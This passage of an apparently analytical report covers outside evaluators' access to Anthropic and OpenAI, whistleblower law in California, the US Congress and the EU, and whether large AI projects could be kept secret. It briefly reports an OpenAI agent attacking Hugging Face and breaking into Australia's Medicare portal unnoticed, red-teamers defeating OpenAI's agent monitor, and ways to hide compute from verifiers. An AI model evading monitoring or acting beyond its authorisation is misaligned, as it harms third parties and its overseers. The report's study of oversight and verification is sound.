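| Not available | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, material outside the agreed scope |
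| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. METR, one of the evaluators, may also publicly disagree with a redaction, provided it does not reveal what the company removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

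Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level need its permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is on that level. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence.

OpenAI's agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks these organisations are good choices but that the terms fall well short of the "employee-level" access Altman had promised. The projects are short, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses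 only internally.

The terms for Apollo show how little these arrangements would help a whistleblower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and they may talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reposts an NPR report. An employee who wanted to report a manager to Apollo would therefore have to let the company know.

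Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is partly reasonable, since staff can be wrong and an evaluator should not print rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers would at least learn that something was missing, as they would under Pozen's proposal for making deep secrets shallower.

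OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluators, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. METR had asked developers on 14 October to allow private interviews with staff, which would do more for worried employees than access to another set of test results.

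Even with limited access, outsiders have found problems that OpenAI missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

Neither arrangement would have solved the problem that worried Balesni and Korbak. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR but to withhold model architectures, because it considers the risk of leaking them too high. An employee who thought a new design would make a model's reasoning unreadable could not take the design to METR, even though adopting it might be the company's most important safety decision that year. METR could measure how readable the reasoning was only after the company had paid to train the model, and only if it had access to the model.

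## Legal protection for people who report AI risks

An employee who cannot report a concern to an evaluator can still report it to the government. But in most of the United States, the law protects her from being fired only if she reports something illegal, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law.

The United States has no general whistleblower statute. Federal laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that existing protections generally cover only reports of violations. The 2024 letter "A Right to Warn" complained about this limit because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated", as quoted by the legal research group LawAI.

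### A lawful danger

Suppose Ana, an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco, maintains the servers for a new model. The company has not released the model, but thousands of copies are writing and running code on the company's systems, and the monitoring software checks one in ten of their actions. Ana thinks the copies could break into other companies' computers before anyone noticed. Her managers say they will improve the monitoring after the next release. No statute sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the company has kept every promise in its published safety rules. Ana writes to California's attorney general, and a month later the company fires her.

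California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would not help Ana, because it protects only reports of broken laws and rules. She would be better off in New York, where section 740 of the Labor Law also covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Two federal laws use the same phrase: the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, and 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which covers the staff of federal contractors. If Ana's company sells its models to the government, she might have a claim under section 4712. But Congress wrote that section to address misconduct on government contracts, and a court might not apply it to a danger unrelated to a contract.

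### California's SB 53

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal deployment. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those internal risks.

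The whistleblower provisions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) protect only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model causing death after escaping its developer's control. A member of the developer's safety team would qualify, but a colleague who runs its servers probably would not.

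Ben would still need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Ben fears a cyberattack, but one that exposed a single company's files would probably fall far below the threshold, so he would have to argue that a much worse attack was foreseeable.

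Ben may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over him, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, although the same law requires that office to accept reports of safety incidents from the public.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and every quarter they must show the reports and responses to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the attack on Hugging Face had made a formal report of this kind, it would at least have reached the directors.

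If the company dismissed Ben and he sued, he would have to show that his report was probably a contributing factor. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule matters most when it is unclear whether the company's reason is a pretext, because the doubt then counts against the company. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and when deciding this must consider how the dismissal might frighten other employees. If Ben wins, the company may have to pay his legal fees. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to failures to publish, report or follow the safety plan, but not to retaliation.

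SB 53 could also protect Ana indirectly, because it makes it illegal for a large company to break its own published plan or make a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Ana's employer had promised to check every action, she would have been reporting a violation of the law, and section 1102.5 would have protected her even though she is not a covered employee. However, a company can narrow this protection by promising less in its plan.

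In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the law's protection of internal reports and its requirement to tell employees about their rights. But those notices go only to covered employees, so Ana might never get one.

### The federal bill

Senator Charles Grassley, who defended Frederic Whitehurst in the 1990s, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report either of two things:

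- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire the most advanced AI technology by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security would have fitted this definition well.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

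The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so Ana would qualify. She could report to a supervisor, to someone else in the company with authority to act, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress. Her letter to California's attorney general is less certain to count. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want the bill to name state attorneys general and cover breaches of state AI laws.

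The larger difficulty for Ana is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Her managers did respond, by promising better monitoring later. Gitau and colleagues argue that an employer could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. They slightly overstate the problem, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation, so Ana wouldn't have to prove that her managers were wrong. But no federal whistleblower law uses the phrase, and she would have to decide whether to report before any court had interpreted it. The bill would lose very little if the phrase were removed, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

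Ana would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would be entitled to her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The company could not use a contract to waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The bill offers no reward. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually offers rewards only when it passes standards for a whole industry.

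Congress has not passed any of this. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure avoids a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

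At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and it was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. If neither text passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

Another federal bill could weaken California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the FRONTIER Act would replace state safety rules for the most powerful models with federal ones. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal ones. If Congress overrode SB 53's safety rules, employees would lose a ground for reporting as well as their protections, because they can now report violations of those rules.

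### The European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it lists. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. Under the Directive, a breach is conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules.

This law still seems to be about violations, but the AI Act turns many more dangers into violations. Under Article 55, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing and using them. If that duty applied to Ana's company, poor monitoring might be a breach, and she would need only reasonable grounds to believe what she reported. But the Act mainly covers models placed on the European market and exempts research and development before that point, so it probably doesn't cover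 an unreleased model working inside a San Francisco office.

If Ana worked in the company's Dublin office, she would be much better protected. The Directive sets only a minimum, and Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also covers warnings that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken a law. Under the Directive, a court must also presume that a dismissal after a protected report was retaliation, and the employer has to justify it. A European court could, however, do little for an employee dismissed in California.

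In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online reporting channel to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. An insider can write in any official EU language and receive follow-up questions through the system while remaining anonymous. For the channel's first eight months, the Directive did not protect people whose reports concerned only the AI Act. Ana could use the channel to warn the AI Office from San Francisco, but she would still have to rely on American law to protect her job.

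### Arguments against protection

Companies can object that reports will expose trade secrets. A confidential report to an official does much less damage than publication, and SB 53 keeps covered employees' reports out of public records and directs officials to consider trade secrets before passing them on. But American law does not fully settle the issue. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so Ana is again unprotected. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and her employer could argue that handing over design documents was not lawful. The EU Directive treats the disclosure of a trade secret as lawful if the report meets the Directive's conditions.

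Another objection is that nobody knows what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". Gitau and colleagues answer that the phrase has three decades of case law behind it. That answer is good for ordinary hazards but weaker for AI, because the cases concern government work and experts disagree enormously about how likely the worst outcomes are. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion look more precise, but Ben can't calculate whether a cyberattack that has not happened would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion.

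Protection might also encourage frivolous claims. The federal bill offers no rewards, so the main risk is that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work will report something first and then claim retaliation. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes reports of invented dangers, and an employer can defend itself with earlier records of the poor work. But the requirement does not exclude sincere people who are wrong, and a company would still have to spend time and money answering the claim.

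The objection that officials lack expertise seems the most serious. Lawyers in an attorney general's office may not know whether checking one action in ten is dangerous. They could ignore a good warning or raise the alarm over a bad one. The usual remedy is to send reports to a specialist body, as Europe does and as Beri and Baker propose for the United States. Insiders can also get a second opinion before they report. AIWI, the campaign group led by Karl Koch, runs a service that lets them question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Neither remedy guarantees that an official will act, which mattered more to the federal employees surveyed in 1981 than protection from retaliation.

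### Proposals for better laws

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state commissioned before passing SB 53, identified two important choices in designing whistleblower protections: whether to cover contractors and other third parties as well as employees, and whether to protect good-faith reports of risks when no law has been broken. The legislature left contractors out, and it protected reports that involved no lawbreaking only if the danger was potentially catastrophic.

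In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (August 2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, propose changes to the federal bills. They prefer Grassley's bill to California's law because the bill's danger standard is much broader, but they see three gaps.

The first problem is that the bill makes a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable only after someone has spoken. An employee may say nothing if she does not know this or if she fears a lawsuit, even one she would win. The proposed solution is to copy Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the financial regulator. The rule forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. One company paid an $18 million penalty under this rule. California already forbids frontier developers to sign contracts that would stop covered employees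 from making protected reports.

The second gap is that the bills cover only people whom a company pays. Invited testers and academics may also find serious flaws, but they aren't covered, and the company can close their accounts. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to close an account, but they worry that companies will use the same terms against researchers who report unwelcome results.

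The third change concerns equity, which OpenAI used to put pressure on Daniel Kokotajlo. The bill provides for double back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half is equity and a court excludes it, double back pay would give her only about $557,000 for each year out of work, the same as she would have earned in the job. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence that makes taking back equity an unlawful form of retaliation. This is probably the easiest of the three changes to make and the hardest to argue against.

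Koch and his co-authors had already published a longer list of proposals in July. As under existing California law, courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. An employee whose visa depends on the company could stay and work in the country while her complaint was pending. Companies that retaliated could be fined up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. The 90-day rule would help Ana a great deal, but employees who expected to be dismissed would also be more tempted to report something just beforehand.

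### Contractors, classified work and the press

The table shows how the three sets of rules treat people and disclosures at the edge of the law.

| Situation | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | Probably not covered | Not covered against the AI company | Covered if the evaluator is a contractor or supplier |
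| Unpaid outside tester | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only in a work-related role |
| Classified work | Largely excluded | No special provision | Left mainly to national law |
| Disclosure to a journalist | Not covered | Not covered | Covered under conditions |

An evaluator's staff may be the first outsiders to notice that an AI company has misreported its test results. Under the federal bill, their own employer could not punish them for telling a regulator, but the AI company could still end their access or stop working with the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone given access by a company under a written agreement. They point out that Congress has had to widen whistleblower laws before. Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under a 2002 corporate fraud law, many because the whistleblower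 worked for a subsidiary.

Government work is harder to cover. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It might therefore not protect an engineer who reported that a model seemed unsafe for a secret military system. The federal bill does not exclude such work, but it provides no special channel for reporting classified information. The safest recipient would be a cleared inspector general or congressional committee. An employee who gave the information to a newspaper could face charges under the Espionage Act.

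Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosures to the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent, but not if the information was classified. The EU Directive already has similar conditions. Gitau and colleagues overstate the novelty of letting US employees go straight to the public when they call it unprecedented. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' missions during a hijacking alert. The Whistleblower Protection Act protected him. The federal AI bill uses that Act's danger standard but does not include its protection for disclosures to journalists.

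Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside researchers among the people an employee may safely tell. Tomek Korbak's messages to METR would not have counted as protected reports under either, even if everything he wrote was true and important.

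## Could a large AI project be kept secret today?

Protecting whistleblowers would matter less if outsiders could discover a dangerous AI project without them. Satellites and trade records make a large data centre hard to hide. They are much less useful for finding research that needs only a few chips, or for learning what a known company does with computers whose location is public.

### A large data centre

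AI companies train their largest models in data centres full of specialised chips. Researchers often measure these sites in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, including the servers and network equipment around them.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database updated on 23 November 2026, tracks the largest sites, which can go from empty land to operation in under two years. According to its *Methodology*, the research group finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their power, computing capacity and cost using permits and company statements. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, it used land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of the cooling equipment. TechSpot reports that the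 resulting estimate was about 691 megawatts, with construction costs of $18 billion so far. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the firm SemiAnalysis sells similar tracking to businesses, so this kind of surveillance no longer requires a spy agency.

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a large AI project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what an observer could see of projects of different sizes.

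| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside one that size would look odd. Electricity use stands out less at smaller sites. There are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

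The 10-megawatt limit comes from one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody has disguised the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with a disguise, hiding even a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible.

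Chip purchases provide another check, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines and memory they require. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. That would be enough for several very large secret clusters, although many of the untraced chips presumably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. The sites Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it has looked only for large ones.

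### Under the sea or under a factory

Some researchers have worried that a state could hide a data centre on the seabed, where the water would cool the chips. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney for two years, and they failed about one eighth as often as servers on land. But the capsule used only 240 kilowatts. Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100 chips would need 75 to 100 capsules, each much more powerful than Microsoft's, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

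This underwater site would be hard to find once it was running. In most coastal waters the current would disperse its heat before a satellite could detect any warming at the surface. A listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of its transformers, and ships and wind farms make a similar sound.

Building and repairing it would be much harder to hide. Few shipyards can make the capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the heavy power cables. Repairs could be frequent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Some faults can be fixed without touching the equipment, but cleaning or reconnecting an optical cable can't, and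 each visit to the seabed would require a ship.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to put its chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where deliveries and staff attract less attention. Electricity would still be a problem, but a solvable one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large site without using the public grid. It also estimates that the amount of work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the computing work that takes 150 megawatts today would take only about 14 in five years, close to the limit of what the satellite test could find.

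For now, hiding a very large data centre is more like hiding Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which stayed secret for only about two years, than hiding a chemical laboratory. But several smaller sites, or a single carefully disguised one, could stay hidden for longer.

### Research on a few chips

AI research projects can be much smaller than the data centres that use their results. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on research that makes AI more capable. He concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, even though he has helped to draft a treaty containing such a ban and so has some reason to hope that it is enforceable. The only conspicuous physical ingredients of AI research are chips and data centres, and much of the research needs few chips.

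Scher cites a 2025 study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, about the number in a single server. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

A small secret group would still have trouble producing a leading model. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some important techniques show their full benefit only at a large scale. The group would therefore need a bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. If it borrowed one that inspectors were monitoring, they could check the training code for unfamiliar methods. It is still unclear how much a shortage of chips slows research, and if the effect is small, the need for a bigger cluster would hinder a secret group less.

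AI researchers may be easier to watch than chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter for the most advanced AI. They usually write down their ideas and results, leaving records that a search could find, and some might publish forbidden work on principle. He guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

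Georgy Flerov inferred that a secret atomic bomb project existed because physics papers had stopped appearing. A similar inference would be harder to make about AI, because the leading companies already withhold much of their research and a researcher who stops publishing may have just changed jobs.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban, including interviews, sting operations and short-notice inspections. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. That is probably right for small groups, because they may leave nothing for other methods to find.

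### What a known company does with its computers

A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not whether a company is using the chips to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run one the public has never heard of. Measurements of power use can help distinguish training from other work, but they are too coarse to show what the company is training a model to do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why testing the company's public products doesn't help much either. The company may be using a different model internally. A dishonest company might also recognise a tester's questions or internet address and supply better-behaved answers. And a test shows how a model behaves, but not how the company trained it. Sudden scientific or commercial success might suggest that a company had a secret model, but it could come months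 after the model was first used and could have other causes.

A known data centre is therefore a very good place to hide a secret project. It already has the chips, power and staff, and its cover story is mostly true, as it was at the Biopreparat plants that could make real medicines. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before announcing it and didn't need to hide a building to keep it secret.

### Six kinds of check

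Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, propose six layers of checks on companies and states that use thousands of chips for months at a time. They would have to declare their large clusters and what they use them for, and the checks are meant to detect false or missing declarations.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Owners or manufacturers might tamper with them |
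| Network taps | Devices examine the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and check that it accounts for the chips' total activity | Important technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
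| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A complete version of any one layer could in principle detect a violation alone, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The three technical layers still need much more testing or years of further work, while the other three use methods that states already know. A good lie detector would make the interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it. Scher includes lie detection among his 28 methods, although he notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening staff.

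### Making it possible to report

The whistleblower programme is the most detailed of the staff-based proposals. It would first give employees a safe way to talk to inspectors. Encrypted messages don't protect an employee whose computer is compromised or who works in front of a camera, so the company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. All visits would be the same length so that a whistleblower would not stand out. The company might leave some people out or send impostors, but the people it did send could report the deception.

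This anonymity would be the main protection from retaliation. The programme could also offer money or asylum, and Scher suggests extending asylum to the whistleblower's family. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that the inspectors can confirm independently, to discourage invented allegations.

An employee may also have useful evidence without knowing about a violation. During her visit, she could read what the company had declared about her work. Representatives of the company and of the inspectors would be in the room, but neither could see her screen. An engineer who had spent three months on a training run might notice that the company had declared only one month, even if she did not know what the model was for. Compartmentalisation would protect the company much less under this system, because an employee who knew only a small part of the project could still show that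 the declaration was false.

The company and the inspectors would agree in advance which subjects employees could discuss, and nobody could hand over models, data or code. If inspectors pressed for more, employees could tell the company. Tomek Korbak has asked OpenAI for rules like these.

Baker and colleagues are not sure the programme would work, because a state could limit the violation to a few carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance, and those people might all lie. The programme also covers only large projects, since a small one may have so few staff that none would object.

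*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that Scher worked on, is more optimistic. It argues that states would sign such a treaty only if many people were worried about AI, in which case some of the people on a secret project would probably be worried too. This is plausible for technicians and suppliers, whom a project has to recruit in large numbers, but less so for the central researchers, because a government that had decided to cheat would choose people who agreed with it.

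### The argument from fewer insiders

All of this depends on a project involving enough people who might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. These lists probably omit many people who built or maintained the data centres. But AI models are increasingly able to write code and run experiments. Baker and colleagues warn that projects could therefore need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

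Under the leak formula, a secret known to 529 people for two years has about a 93 per cent chance of exposure if each person leaks at the rate estimated from Google's Dragonfly project. With 50 people, the chance is 22 per cent. The exact figures are unreliable because the leak rate comes from one case, but at any fixed rate the expected number of leaks falls in proportion to the number of insiders.

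Automation could also change who remains on a project. A manager who wants to do something dangerous now has to persuade a team of researchers to help, and some may refuse, resign or tell a regulator. If AI models could do the research, he would need to persuade only a few colleagues and could choose the most loyal. There would be fewer insiders, and each would be less likely to leak. With so few people to persuade, he could also attempt something worse than a large team would accept.

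Baker and colleagues answer that people would still be needed to lead the organisation, build and maintain its data centres and oversee its models. This is a good answer for a hidden data centre, because an electrician knows that the building exists and could tell an inspector where it is. It is much weaker when the secret is what a known company does with its computers, because an electrician at a declared site does not know what the chips are calculating, and the leaders who remain are the people most likely to have approved the project.

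### How much research still needs people?

AI research was not fully automated by the middle of 2026. Scher's informed judgement in June was that humans remained important in frontier AI research, though he expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. The frequent faults during Llama 3's training suggest that even a project with no human researchers would need technicians for some time.

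But the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows that an AI model can already do something serious without anyone inside the company knowing. OpenAI wasn't hiding a project from its staff, so the case only partly supports the argument. Automation can also expose a secret, as it did when Hugging Face noticed it was under attack and went public.

AI models might report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to train automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and alert somebody. A company could remove this training, but whoever removed it would know about the violation. That might be only one or two people, so the requirement would help most if inspectors could also check the model.

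### Why a small team might still leak

People change jobs, so the number who have known a secret can be much larger than the number working on it at any one time. Daniel Kokotajlo and Suchir Balaji both spoke to the press after leaving OpenAI, when the company could no longer fire them. If a company replaced departing researchers with AI models, it would stop adding people who know its secrets, but the researchers who had left would still know them. A state could do more than a company to stop people from leaving or talking.

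A hardware security researcher told Baker and colleagues that only a handful of American groups are very good at attacking chips, and that their members know each other. A project that needed to defeat chips' security features would probably have to recruit from those groups, and colleagues might notice if several people took jobs they would not describe. But a government can vet and watch a small community more easily than a large one.

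Digital records let a single insider leak more than before, as Edward Snowden showed. AI research produces code, logs and messages that an insider could copy. But employers can restrict access to these records and trace who opened them, and a project with fewer human staff would have fewer accounts to watch.

Rival intelligence services may be the biggest obstacle to secrecy, because they don't have to rely on whistleblowers. They can bribe someone, intercept messages or break into a computer. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. A secret AI project run by a major company or state would attract much better-equipped intruders than the hacker who reached OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. But a government that found such a project might prefer to copy it or negotiate in private,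 and the public could remain unaware for years, as it did after Britain and the United States learned the scale of Biopreparat.
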